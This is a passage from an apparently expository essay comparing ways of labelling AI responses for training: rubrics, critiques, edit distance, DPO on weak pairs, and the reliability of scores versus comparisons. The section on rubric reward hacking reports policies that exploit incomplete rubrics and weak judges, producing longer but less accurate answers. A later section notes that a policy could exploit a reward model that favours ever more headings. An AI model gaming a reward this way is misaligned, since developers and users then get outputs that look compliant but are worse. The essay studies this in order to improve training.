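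In this method, the model is not given the size of the shortfall, because the pairs record only that one version comes after another. CH-Wang and colleagues say they cannot estimate how much each revision improves the response. Some revisions may even make it temporarily worse, because a half-revised text can be inconsistent in style or purpose. A developer could try using the number of disliked passages as a rough measure of shortfall, but annotators hardly ever marked exactly the same passages.

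### Written critiques as a reward

Annotators can also describe the faults in words. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* uses their descriptions to train a generative reward model, which writes a critique of two responses before choosing between them. Training usually rewards such a model whenever it picks the same response as the annotator. With only two possible answers, the model can often pick the right one even when its critique is flawed.

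In one example, two responses explained the causes of the French Revolution, and the annotator rejected one for historical inaccuracies. The reward model rejected the same response but wrote that both were factually correct and that the other was better organized. In tests of several models, including leading ones of the time, between 26% and 44% of correct choices came with a flawed critique.

To discourage this, the researchers added a bonus for finding the same faults as the annotator. The reward model gets 0 points for a wrong choice and 1 for a correct one. A correct choice gets up to one extra point if the main points of the reward model's critique overlap enough with those of the annotator's. The overlap score balances how many of the annotator's points the reward model found against how many of the reward model's points the annotator also made. Another language model extracts and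 matches the points.

Human critiques are expensive, so the researchers used squared error to train an auxiliary model to predict the reward from the prompt, the two responses and the reward model's critique. The auxiliary model could then score critiques for preference data that had only choices. They kept updating it during training because the reward model's critiques changed, and a fixed scorer became less accurate.

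The bonus raised the accuracy of choices on all seven tests, by between 0.4 and 3.2 percentage points. It also made the critiques more useful. When an editing model rewrote programs using only the advice in the critiques, 87.2% of the results were correct, compared with 82.3% when the critiques came from a reward model trained only on choices. The researchers also trained a policy against each reward model. AI judges preferred the policy from the critique-trained reward model in 52% of comparisons and the other policy in 39%, with the rest tied.

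The reward model still only picks the better of two responses, so it has no zero point to mark a response that matches the desired output. An annotator could strongly reject both responses, and the label would still record only which one was less bad. The critiques help the model distinguish the responses by describing what is wrong with them, but they don't measure how far each falls short.

### Counting unmet criteria

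A rubric records both. It lists what a good response to a particular prompt must do, and an annotator or AI judge marks each criterion as met or unmet. In the method of Gunjal and colleagues, the reward is

reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

The eight-point example is effectively a rubric with eight equal criteria. The four summaries would score 1, 0.875, 0.25 and 0.125, and the unmet criteria would show which points were missing. For medical and scientific questions, Gunjal and colleagues had a language model write between 7 and 20 criteria per prompt from a reference answer. They gave essential criteria a weight of 1, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Avoiding a common error, which they call a pitfall, had a weight of 0.9.

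A program can check some criteria without a judge. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) attaches a correct value, such as a time or the letter of a multiple-choice answer, to each of these criteria. Language models judge only the criteria that require understanding.

On HealthBench, policies trained with rubrics written from reference answers scored 35.9%, compared with 31.7% when the judge in training compared responses with the reference answer itself. Rubrics written by people did about as well, at 34.8%. For both rubric scores, the judge read the rubric and then gave an overall rating from 1 to 10. Adding up fixed weights for the rubric's items usually worked less well. HealthBench also grades responses with rubrics, so the test may have favoured policies trained on them.

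Training the policy on these rewards removes much of the information they contain. Gunjal and colleagues used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which generates several responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If a group contains only the two-point and one-point summaries, their rewards of 0.25 and 0.125 become 1 and −1. The rewards for the complete summary and the seven-point one would also become 1 and −1.

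The policy therefore gets the same push toward the less bad of two poor summaries as toward the better of two good ones, just as it would from forced choices. Subtracting the average removes absolute quality, which the policy doesn't need if the differences between rewards are right. Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the size of those differences, so a group with rewards of 1 and 0.125 would again give 1 and −1. Developers who collect shortfalls to tell important improvements from trivial ones would have to skip that division.

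### Small edits that fix grave errors

Counting faults treats them as equally serious unless someone gives them different weights. Suppose a response reads "You should take this drug with alcohol", and the annotator inserts "not". One edit to seven words gives a normalized edit distance of 0.14. Another response gives the right advice in seven clumsy words, and the annotator replaces three of them, for a distance of 0.43. If the penalty strength β is 0.1 and both responses were equally likely at the start, the best policy would produce the dangerous response 17 times as often as the clumsy one. An annotator choosing between the two would have picked the clumsy one, so here edit distance is worse than a forced choice.

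The standard solution to counting all edits equally is to record how serious each fault is. In an example from Fernandes and colleagues, a system translates a Portuguese sentence praising the country's food as "The worst food in the world are Portuguese." Changing "worst" to "best" and "are" to "is" takes one edit each. Professional translators often evaluate translations with Multidimensional Quality Metrics, a scheme that records the type and severity of each error. They would mark "worst" as a major accuracy error and "are" as a minor fluency error. If a major error counted for ten points and a minor one for one, the total would mainly reflect the reversed meaning.

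Even with weights, many small successes can outweigh one disastrous error. For example, a rubric might have four essential criteria weighted 1 each and one pitfall weighted 0.9, as Gunjal and colleagues suggest. A response that meets all the essential criteria but falls into the pitfall scores 4 / 4.9, or 0.82. One that avoids the pitfall but misses an essential criterion scores 3.9 / 4.9, or 0.80. The first response ranks higher, which is wrong if the pitfall is recommending a fatal dose.

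*V-Rubrics* (2026), which concerns questions about images, instead treats a confirmed pitfall as a veto that cancels the credit for the final answer and for every other criterion. A response with the fatal dose would then earn no credit for its other merits. But two vetoed responses both lose all their credit, so training can't favor the less bad one. A developer could avoid this by making the penalty very large but finite.

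Small but serious errors are also a problem for comparisons. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, had a language model insert a single fault into each good response, changing as little as possible. In one example, a database command meant to delete inactive accounts is missing its condition, so it deletes every account. The same model and a weaker one then tried to repair the responses, with and without simulated user feedback. Feedback raised the share of faults repaired from 86% to 96% for the stronger model and from 43% to 78% for the weaker one.

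The researchers then selected the cases where only the revision made with feedback had fixed the fault. An AI judge comparing the two revisions chose the fixed one 81% of the time for the weaker model but only 55% for the stronger one, not much better than chance. When the same judge instead read a description of the correct fix and decided whether a single revision had made it, its verdicts on the planted faults agreed closely with people's. A clear description of the desired output seems to help a judge notice faults that are easy to miss in a side-by-side comparison, at least when the judge is a language model.

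### Several equally good answers

Most requests have many good answers, so the distance to any one of them can be misleading. Snover and colleagues compare a translation that begins "this week the Saudis denied information" with a reference that begins "Saudi Arabia denied this week information". The only other difference is that the translation leaves out "American" before "New York Times". The translation is fluent and means nearly the same thing, but matching the reference takes four edits, or 31% of the reference's 13 words.

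Their solution is to measure the distance to the nearest acceptable output:

shortfall(y) = the smallest value of d(y, z) over all acceptable outputs z

where d is the edit distance. No one can list every acceptable translation, but someone who edits the system's own output only as much as necessary will arrive at one close to it. In a test on 100 Arabic sentences, this reduced the average edit rate from 49.6% with four existing references to 33.5%. Many of the edits that disappeared had replaced one suitable word with another.

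The result depends partly on the editor's effort and skill. Snover and colleagues coached their annotators to make as few edits as possible, because people with no incentive to do so would do whatever was easiest, such as copying a reference. In earlier trials with more experienced annotators, the reduction was about 50% instead of 33%. Annotators also tended to be too lenient, and a second group that checked the corrected sentences changed an average of 0.63 more words per sentence.

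The method suits responses that are nearly right. If a story misunderstands the request, small edits may not be enough to fix it, and the annotator will replace it entirely. The edit distance for two such stories then depends mostly on their length, even if one has a much better idea. Comparing the stories would at least record which one is better.

A judge who scores responses against a reference answer can give full marks to a different answer that is just as good, but may be tempted to favor answers that resemble the reference. A rubric can allow for variety by listing only what every good answer needs. This works for a summary with eight required points but is harder for a poem, because a list of what all good poems share would leave out most of what makes any one of them good.

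### An incomplete or unknown standard

A list of requirements can be correct and still describe the desired output badly. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies on rubrics for medical and scientific questions, then used three leading language models to compare responses from before and after training. The judges preferred the trained medical policy on 86% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78% when they didn't. Training had made responses more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

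Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics' criteria are the cause. About 90% of the weight went to things a response should contain, and less than 9% to checking that its claims were true or that it avoided something unwanted. Listing the facts an answer needs is much easier than listing all the ways it could go wrong. In the eight-point example, a summary that covers all eight points and adds three invented ones would get full marks. A longer response is likely to meet more criteria, and nothing in such a rubric discourages the policy from writing more.

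Judges also make mistakes when they apply a rubric. During training with a weak judge on medical questions, the share of newly earned credit that all three stronger models rejected rose from 39% to 65%. In many of these cases, the response met only part of a criterion or mentioned the right topic without making the required claim. With a stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. But the policy that did worse without the rubric had trained with this stronger judge, so better judging did not make up for an incomplete rubric.

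Sometimes the annotator does not know what the desired output is. Developers can partly solve this by giving annotators the knowledge they lack. For example, Snover and colleagues' editors could not read Arabic and relied on existing translations for the meaning. When Gunjal and colleagues had a language model write rubrics without reference answers, the score on HealthBench fell from 35.9% to 32.0%. Annotators need less knowledge to mark faults. They can object to an unsupported claim without knowing the truth, but they will miss omissions if they do not know what should have been included.

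If no one has a complete answer, annotators can only measure how far a response falls short of the best answer they know. Suppose a complete summary has eight points, but nobody has noticed two of them, so an annotator expects only six. The poor summaries then appear to fall short by four and five points instead of six and seven. Their order and margin are still right, and the two-point error would not affect policy training if it were the same for every response. But summaries with six, seven and eight points all appear to have no shortfall, so the policy gains nothing by including the last two points. If the same annotator compared the six-point and eight-point summaries side by side, they might notice what the shorter one left out and choose the longer one.

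## Does training on pairs of poor responses help or harm?

Experiments on whether training on pairs of poor responses improves the policy seem to conflict. In some, the policy wrote better responses than those in the training pairs. In others, it learned far more from pairs of good responses than from pairs of poor ones.

### Training on wrong answers only

The most extreme test uses pairs in which both answers are wrong. In *Varying Shades of Wrong*, Yao, Ding and colleagues (2024) chose four tasks where one wrong answer can be closer to the truth than another. In one task, a language model has to find the shortest path through a network. If the shortest path has length 5, an answer of length 8 is less wrong than one of length 11. The other tasks were filling three blanks in a knowledge puzzle, writing an accurate biography and answering questions that require common sense.

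Three language models answered each question ten times, and the researchers threw away the correct answers. A language model judged which answer in a pair was less wrong, without seeing the correct answer. The researchers used DPO to train Meta's open model Llama 3 8B on 4,000 of these pairs. At best, 7.0% of its answers became correct, and those that were still wrong came 9.0% closer to the truth on the researchers' measures.

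The labels were noisy, since even the best judge picked the less wrong answer only 70.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In a hundred such labels, 29 are wrong and cancel out 29 correct ones, leaving only 42 to learn from. Yao and colleagues recommend keeping only the pairs in which the judge gave the two answers very different scores, because its choices were more reliable there.

### Preferring weak responses to weaker ones

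In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) cite this result as early evidence for their broader claim that the difference in quality between two responses (the "delta") can improve a policy even if the policy already writes better responses than either of them.

In a first experiment, researchers started with UltraFeedback, a public dataset of responses from many models, and removed every response from a model about as good as Llama 3.2 3B or better. Training Llama 3.2 3B to imitate the remaining chosen responses lowered its average on eight benchmarks from 57.8 to 54.0. Training it on the same pairs with DPO instead raised the average from 57.8 to 59.0. For the larger Llama 3.1 8B, the average fell from 63.9 to 56.1 with imitation and rose from 63.9 to 64.5 with DPO.

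The main experiment simplified Tülu 3, an openly published recipe for training chatbots. Tülu 3's preference data includes responses from models with 70 billion parameters or more, and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored the responses at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the roughly 265,000 prompts and the eight-billion-parameter starting model, but for each prompt they took the chosen response from a small model and the rejected one from an even smaller model of the same family. They assumed the larger model's response was better instead of having each pair judged. When they checked their best dataset, GPT-4o's judgments matched this assumption in 80.5% of cases.

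| Preference data | Benchmark average of the model that wrote the chosen responses | Benchmark average of the policy after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | Several models, some much stronger | 63.0 |

The best cheap dataset matched the original on the 11 benchmarks. Data from the same pair of Qwen models also matched the original data when used to train another open model, OLMo 2 7B, with an average score of 55.0 against 54.8.

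The chosen responses were not very poor, however. GPT-4o gave those from Qwen 3B an average of 3.98 out of 5, compared with 4.44 for the chosen responses in the Tülu 3 data. Qwen 3B was better than the starting model on seven of the 11 benchmarks, and scored twice as high on competition mathematics. The policy gained an average of 8.1 points on those seven benchmarks and 2.6 on the four where Qwen 3B was weaker. It may therefore have improved partly by learning what Qwen 3B did well.

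The weakest pairs are better evidence for the hypothesis. The starting model scored 76.0 on GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics, and Qwen 1.5B scored 66.2. Training the starting model to prefer Qwen 1.5B's responses to those of the 0.5B model raised its score to 79.8.

Geng and colleagues then paired all seven sizes of Qwen 2.5 with each other, which gave 21 datasets. The policy improved as the average margin grew to about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale, and then levelled off. Once the chosen responses were about as good as the policy's own, making them better added little. When they were much worse, the policy still improved, but by less. Only one of the models that wrote chosen responses, Qwen 1.5B, was much weaker than the policy, so the experiment doesn't show how much worse than the policy's own responses the chosen ones can be before training does harm.

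Training on a consistent difference between paired responses can also make the policy worse. On three tests of whether users can trick a model into giving harmful answers, the policy's average score fell from 90.1 to 74.7 after training on the Qwen 3B and 1.5B pairs. Training on Tülu 3's data also lowered it, to 79.1. Geng and colleagues suspect that the Qwen pairs did more damage because Qwen 3B is itself easier to trick than Qwen 1.5B. If so, treating the larger model's response as the better one helped make the policy less safe.

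### Three headings over two

Geng and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they could measure quality exactly, by counting a response's bold section headings and treating more as better. Llama 3.2 3B used 5.9 headings per response on average. The researchers prepared responses with various numbers of headings, then trained the model either to imitate them or, using DPO, to prefer one to another.

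| Training | Average headings per response afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Imitate responses with 9 headings | 24.6 |
| Imitate responses with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| Imitate responses with 2 headings | 2.9 |
| Prefer 3 headings to 2 | 81.1 |
| Prefer 2 headings to 3 | 1.1 |
| Prefer one response with 3 headings to another with 3 | 6.1 |

Both responses in the "3 over 2" pairs had fewer headings than the model already used. Training the model to imitate either the three-heading or the two-heading responses made it use fewer headings, but training it with DPO to prefer three headings to two made it turn nearly every word into a heading. The two control experiments show that DPO does not add headings regardless of the labels.

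The label on two poor responses was enough to show the model which direction to move in, as defenders of forced choice can fairly say, but not where to stop. If users wanted six headings, training made an almost correct model useless.

Recording the shortfall as a number might not have prevented this. With six headings as the standard, an annotator would score the two responses −3 and −4. A reward model could fit both scores by adding a point for every heading, and would then give 81 headings a score of 75. The developer would at least know that zero is the highest possible score and could cap the reward there. The policy would then get no extra reward for going past six headings, but it would get no penalty for using 81 either.

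Editing the better response to have six headings would not help much either if the edit were used only to make another preference pair, because preferring six headings to three still favors more headings. Training the model to imitate the edited response would give it a target, but a model trained by imitation can also overshoot, as the one that learned from nine headings did.

The data lacks a response with too many headings. Developers who collect new choices during training would soon get one, because the policy would start to produce such responses and annotators would reject them. A forced choice between a response with six headings and one with 20 shows where to stop. The runaway result is therefore mainly a warning about training for a long time on a fixed set of poor pairs. With a fixed set, developers have to limit the training in some other way, such as stopping early or using a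 stronger penalty for departing from the starting model. They also need some measure of absolute quality to know how much to limit it.

### How two weak teachers can improve a stronger student

Geng and colleagues prove that this kind of learning can work in a much simpler setting, in which a model answers yes or no to each input. The model's parameters and the correct rule are each a direction in a space with many dimensions, and the model's error rate is the angle between them divided by 180 degrees. A student that is 80% accurate is therefore 36 degrees off, while teachers that are 70% and 60% accurate are 54 and 72 degrees off, respectively.

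The student learns to prefer the better teacher's answers to the worse teacher's. On average, each update moves it along the better teacher's direction minus the worse teacher's, with both scaled to length one. The cosine of the angle between a teacher's direction and the correct rule is 0.588 for the better teacher and 0.309 for the worse one. The average update therefore has a positive component of 0.279 toward the correct rule, even though the student is already more accurate than both teachers.

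The update also contains the teachers' errors, which do harm if they reinforce the student's own. Such reinforcement is rare because unrelated errors are nearly perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions. According to the paper, at least 90% of such pairs of teachers would improve the student if the space had more than 2,000 dimensions.

The improvement in this example is small and disappears with too much training. If the errors of all three models are unrelated and the data is unlimited, the student's accuracy peaks at about 80.2%. It returns to 80% after roughly twice as much training, then falls toward 57%, which is worse than either teacher. Part of each update still moves the student toward the correct rule, but the teachers' errors build up faster. The labels can't be used to tell when accuracy has passed its peak.

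Language models are much more complicated than this, and the gains in the Tülu 3 experiment were much larger. The proof shows how a comparison can be useful when neither response is worth imitating, but not how often that happens with real text.

### Better pairs teach more

Two other studies started from the same eight-billion-parameter model and found that the quality of the pair matters a great deal. In *AIR*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gathered responses from 17 open models and had a large Llama model score each from 0 to 9. They built three datasets, in which the chosen response scored at least 8 in the first, 7 in the second, and 6 or less in the third. All three had the same mix of score margins between chosen and rejected responses.

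After DPO, the policy trained on the high-scoring pairs averaged 9.35 points more across the benchmarks than the one trained on the low-scoring pairs. The lead was 17.1 points on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult requests. The high-scoring pairs also gave better results when He and colleagues used a different judge. The starting model's own responses scored 6.69 on average, so the chosen responses in the low-scoring pairs were worse than its typical response.

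Because this comparison is between two trained policies, it shows that training on the poor pairs gave worse results, but not that it left the policy worse than before. The comparison is also between the two extremes. When He and colleagues added a requirement for high scores to a recipe that already used better labels and moderate margins, the average rose by only 1.4 points, from 42.6 to 44.0.

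In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) also compared their policies with the starting model. They scored responses with a reward model, then built datasets in which the chosen responses were good or poor and beat the rejected ones by large or small margins. AlpacaEval 2 uses an AI judge to compare a policy's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's and corrects for the judge's preference for long answers. IFEval tests whether a policy follows precise instructions.

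| Chosen responses | Average score of the chosen response | Average margin | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | | | 12.7% | 74.3 |
| Poor, small margin | −6.59 | 1.49 | 21.3% | 72.3 |
| Poor, large margin | −5.15 | 3.45 | 24.3% | 73.8 |
| Good, small margin | −3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4% | 74.2 |
| Good, large margin | −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0% | 76.9 |

Pan and colleagues raised the quality of the chosen responses while keeping their margin over the rejected ones about the same, which added 7.1 or 8.7 points on AlpacaEval. When they instead kept the chosen responses fixed and widened the margin by using worse rejected ones, the gain was only 0.8 or 1.4 points.

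Training on pairs of poor responses can improve one skill while harming another. Even the poorest pairs raised the win rate well above the starting model's but slightly lowered the score for following instructions. The harm was greater with prompts from another dataset, Open Assistant 2. Training on the two lowest of five quality levels raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 12.7% to 15.2% but cut the IFEval score from 74.3 to 66.5.

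Pan and colleagues conclude that the rejected response matters much less than the chosen one. There are exceptions when the rejected response has a specific fault that developers want to remove. In *DharmaOCR*, Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained small models to read text from scanned documents. The models sometimes repeated the same words until they reached the length limit. The researchers used these outputs as rejected responses in DPO, which cut the rate of these failures by up to 87.6%.

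### Can a policy surpass the chosen responses?

Pan and colleagues think it unreasonable to expect a policy trained with DPO to write much better responses than the chosen ones. They derive the policy that minimizes the DPO loss when the chosen and rejected responses to a prompt are independent draws from two distributions:

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · [ p_chosen(y | x) / p_rejected(y | x) ]^(1/β)

The two p's measure how often a response appears among the chosen and the rejected responses, and β is again the strength of the penalty. If β is 1 and the rejected responses come from the starting model π₀, everything cancels except p_chosen, so the ideal policy just reproduces the chosen responses.

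But developers often set β between 0.03 and 0.1, which raises the ratio to a large power. Suppose half of the starting policy's summaries cover one of the eight points and half cover two. Two-point summaries make up 60% of the chosen responses and 40% of the rejected ones. The ideal policy then writes two-point summaries 69% of the time with β at 1, and 99.97% of the time with β at 0.1. At 0.1, its summaries are on average much better than the chosen responses, but no better than the best of them.

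For a complete summary that appears in no pair, the ratio is zero divided by zero, so the formula gives no answer. Pan and colleagues also give a theorem that gradient descent leaves the probability of such a response unchanged. This would be true if training could adjust each response separately, but in a language model the same parameters affect every response. That is how a model trained on pairs with two and three headings came to write 81 headings.

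Another of their theorems helps explain when poor chosen responses do harm. If the chosen responses are fixed and the rejected ones come from the policy as it trains, DPO works almost like imitating the chosen responses. In their tests with good chosen responses, this form of DPO had an AlpacaEval win rate of 37.6%, compared with 35.8% for imitation. With poor chosen responses, it should therefore pull the policy down toward those responses. Geng and colleagues avoided this by taking the rejected responses from a third, weaker model, so that training pushed the policy away from that model's mistakes rather than from its own responses.

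Training on pairs with good chosen responses can also fail. He and colleagues tried pairs in which every chosen response was a high-scoring one from another model and every rejected response was a low-scoring one from the starting model. The trained policy averaged 15.9 on three benchmarks, slightly below the starting model's 16.9. When the chosen and rejected responses each came from a mix of both models, the average was 29.4. The researchers think the first policy learned to recognize which model had written a response instead of what made it good.

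### Two equally poor responses

An experiment in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) seems to suggest that the absolute quality of the responses hardly matters. The researchers selected 2,000 pairs in which both responses were good and 2,000 in which both were bad, then trained two models on each set with DPO. The table gives the models' length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

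| Model | Before DPO | After good pairs | After poor pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 3.73% | 2.68% | 2.88% |
| Mistral 7B | 2.39% | 4.20% | 3.27% |

Training on the good pairs gave slightly worse results than training on the poor ones for Llama and slightly better results for Mistral. The standard errors that Pang and colleagues report for their other policies range from about 0.4 to 1.8 points, so neither difference is strong evidence that either kind of pair is better.

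However, to isolate absolute quality, they used only pairs whose responses had the same score, so the score gave no reason to prefer either one. The experiment is fairly good evidence that a model learns little from tied pairs, whether the responses are good or bad. It doesn't show whether a pair of poor responses is useful when one is clearly better, which is the case Geng and colleagues tested.

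Small margins can do harm in DPO because the loss depends only on how the chosen response's probability changes relative to the rejected one's. If both start at 1%, and the chosen response falls to 0.5% while the rejected one falls to 0.1%, the loss decreases even though both have become less likely. When two responses are nearly alike, it is hard to lower the probability of one without lowering the other's.

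The effect on the policy depends on where the lost probability goes and on how good the two responses are in absolute terms. When Geng and colleagues trained the policy to prefer responses from the largest Qwen model to those from the next two sizes down, both probabilities fell and the policy became worse than it had been before training. They suspect that this fall is especially harmful when both responses are much better than the policy's own, because training then suppresses good behaviour. If both responses are terrible, the fall might be harmless or even useful, provided that the probability moves to something better.

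Pang and colleagues propose using DPO only when the margin is clear and imitating the chosen response when it is not. On Llama 3 8B, treating about a tenth of the pairs as unclear raised the win rate from 9.4% with ordinary DPO to 14.4%, but treating about half as unclear lowered it to 3.8%. The method has a drawback when both responses are poor, since it would teach the policy to write the less bad one.

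### What counts as poor

Much of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "poor". A response can be poor by a fixed standard, because it would not satisfy a user, or poor compared with what the policy already writes. The floor that Geng and colleagues found is relative to the policy. In the experiment by He and colleagues, the low-scoring group was also poor in this sense, because its chosen responses fell below the policy's average.

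In ordinary human feedback, both responses usually come from the current policy. If the annotator picks the better one, it beats the policy's median response to that prompt 75% of the time, because both responses fall below the median only 25% of the time. On a hard prompt, both may be useless to the user, but the chosen one is seldom far below the policy's usual standard. Such a pair would normally be above the floor, and the results on responses from much weaker models do not show that training on it would do harm.

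Training on such pairs may not help much, though. In the experiment closest to this case, Geng and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B's own responses as the chosen ones and a smaller Llama's as the rejected ones. The average on eight benchmarks rose by only 0.4 points, from 63.9 to 64.3. Reversing the labels lowered it to 63.2, so the direction of the preference mattered.

The choice of benchmarks explains part of the remaining conflict. Geng and colleagues found that chosen responses better than the policy's own added little, while Pan and colleagues found large gains from better ones. Those gains, of 7.1 and 8.7 points, were on AlpacaEval, where an AI judge picks the better answer. On tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions, the datasets Pan and colleagues compared differed by only 0.7 to 3.1 points. Geng and colleagues used AlpacaEval as one of 11 benchmarks, whereas AI judges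 graded four of the six that He and colleagues used. Better chosen responses seem to improve a policy's writing more than its accuracy.

Label noise probably accounts for some of the rest. He and colleagues matched the margins of their good and poor pairs on the judge's scale, but a two-point lead may be less reliable among bad responses than the same lead among good ones. They suggest that low-scoring pairs amplify noise, though they did not measure how often the judge was wrong in each group. If it was wrong more often about bad responses, more careful annotators could recover some of the lost 9.35 points without changing the kind of label.

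All these experiments trained the policy directly on preference pairs, nearly always with DPO. Geng and colleagues also tried SimPO, a related method that doesn't use the starting model's probabilities, and got an average of 62.4, compared with 63.4 for DPO. None of the experiments trained a separate reward model, so applying their results to one takes some guesswork. A policy trained with DPO may already be able to write a better response and need only a small push toward it. A reward model has to score that better response correctly when it appears, and may keep scoring responses through a long period of reinforcement learning. If it had learned that more headings are always better, the policy would have much longer to exploit the mistake.

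### Throwing poor pairs away

Developers can discard pairs of poor responses, but they may lose useful data. *Instruction Quality Matters* (Lee, Lee and Chang, 2026) had Llama 3 8B answer 32,000 prompts from UltraFeedback and trained the model on the resulting pairs. The paper compared training on all the pairs, filtering them by reward-model score, and rewriting the prompts that had led to poor responses.

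| Training data | Win rate on MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2 win rate, corrected for length |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 39.7% | 11.9% |
| Filtered pairs | 34.1% | 9.0% |
| Pairs from rewritten prompts | 47.8% | 18.8% |

Filtering made the policy worse on both tests. It also left fewer pairs to train on, which may account for part of the loss.

Rewriting prompts worked better because some pairs are poor as a result of the prompt, not the model. If a prompt is ambiguous or lacks information, every response to it may fail, and labeling those responses in more detail would not help much. Lee and colleagues had the model write two responses to each prompt and checked whether the worse one reached a minimum score. If it did not, GPT-4o explained what was wrong with the prompt and revised it, and the model responded again, up to three times. Only about 30% of the original responses reached the minimum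 score, so GPT-4o revised most of the prompts.

Revising the prompt produces better responses to compare, and annotators still only choose the better one. It suits prompts that are badly written, but not those that are clear and too hard for the model. It can also change what the user asked for, though human reviewers found that 88.4% of the revised prompts kept their original purpose.

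## Can annotators judge shortfall as reliably as they choose?

Labels that record how far a response falls short help only if annotators can judge the shortfall reasonably well. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons because people gave them more consistently than scores. Other researchers have tested this on material ranging from piano notes to chatbot answers. Comparisons usually do better, but the difference varies a lot and is sometimes absent.

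### Scoring and comparing the same items

*When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) reports seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each experiment randomly assigned 100 participants either to give every item a number or to pick the larger of two items. The researchers then turned the numbers into choices by checking which of two consecutive items had the higher number, and counted a tie as half an error.

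| Task | Error when choosing | Error when scoring | Median time choosing | Median time scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages of people in photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
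| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Relevance of images to a search | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

Taglines and search images have no correct answer, so for those tasks the error is how often participants disagreed with each other.

The results suggest that people choose between two items by some method other than privately scoring each one and comparing the numbers, and that this method works better. So although anyone can turn two scores into a ranking, the scores may not contain everything that a choice does.

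Comparisons had their largest lead over scores for distances, which few people ever have to estimate in numbers, and their smallest for taglines, the task most like judging a written response. But the test favored scores in one way, because it ranked each participant's own numbers. Someone who scored everything too high was not penalized. A reward model that pools scores from many annotators also has to account for differences between their personal scales.

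### When the noisier method is still better

A score can still be worth having if it is noisier than a choice, because it contains more information. Shah and colleagues worked out the trade-off. They assume that each item has a true quality. A score is that quality plus a random error with standard deviation σ_c, and a choice depends on the difference between two qualities plus a random error with standard deviation σ_o. If annotators spread n judgements evenly over d items, the worst-case squared error per item is

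scores: d · σ_c² / n

comparisons: between 0.0008 · κ · d · σ_o² / n and (5 / κ²) · d · σ_o² / n

Here κ = Φ(2B/σ_o) · [1 − Φ(2B/σ_o)], where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and B is the furthest that any item's quality can be from the average. The factor d / n appears everywhere and cancels, so comparisons are certain to be better if

σ_c² > 5σ_o² / κ²

Which method is more accurate does not depend on the number of items or judgements. In *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues extended the analysis to a wider family of models that includes Bradley–Terry, and again found that both methods' errors shrink at the same rate. A developer therefore cannot expect the worse method to catch up as the dataset grows.

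The condition is very cautious. Since κ is at most 0.25, it requires scores to be about nine times as noisy as comparisons. More useful numbers come from a simpler case, in which annotators judge just two responses and the developer wants to estimate the margin between them. With n scores, half for each response, the squared error is 4σ_c² / n. With n comparisons of two equally good responses, it is about 1.57σ_o² / n, so comparisons give a smaller error when σ_o is less than 1.6 times σ_c. The table gives this limit for three margins. The last column accounts for annotators reading two responses per comparison.

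| Share of annotators who pick the better response | Limit on σ_o / σ_c for the same number of judgements | Limit for the same amount of reading |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.60 | 1.13 |
| 97.7% | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| 99.9% | 0.24 | 0.17 |

Comparisons measure small margins well but large ones poorly, because annotators vote nearly unanimously when the margin is large. This doesn't matter if the developer only needs to know which response is better.

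Shah and colleagues advise developers to collect a few judgements on items with known answers, estimate both kinds of noise, and then pick a method. Such items are easy to make for circles but hard to make for chatbot responses. One way would be to delete known points from complete summaries and measure how well annotators detect the loss.

These results also assume that chains of comparisons connect all the items. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* considers two groups of items with many comparisons inside each group and only one kind of comparison between them. In that case, the worst-case total error grows at least as fast as the cube of the number of items, instead of the square. Typical preference data is even less connected, since nobody compares responses to different prompts.

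### Agreement between annotators

The most careful recent test, *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings on qualities such as composition and brush technique, with five experts for each of three types of painting. They rated each painting from 1 to 5 and also compared the paintings in pairs, with ties allowed. Kendall's W, which measures how similar the experts' rankings were from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings), averaged 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings.

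Each expert compared a painting about 24 times on each quality but rated it only once, which could explain the difference. But Zhao and colleagues report that comparisons still did better than ratings when both methods had the same number of judgements.

They still needed the ratings, because comparisons gave an order but no fixed scale. They used paintings that the experts had rated alike as anchors, and tried two formulas for turning comparisons into scores. The results differed by an average of 0.16 points on the five-point scale with anchors and 0.28 without. A developer who wanted to measure shortfalls could similarly collect careful scores for a few responses and choices for the rest.

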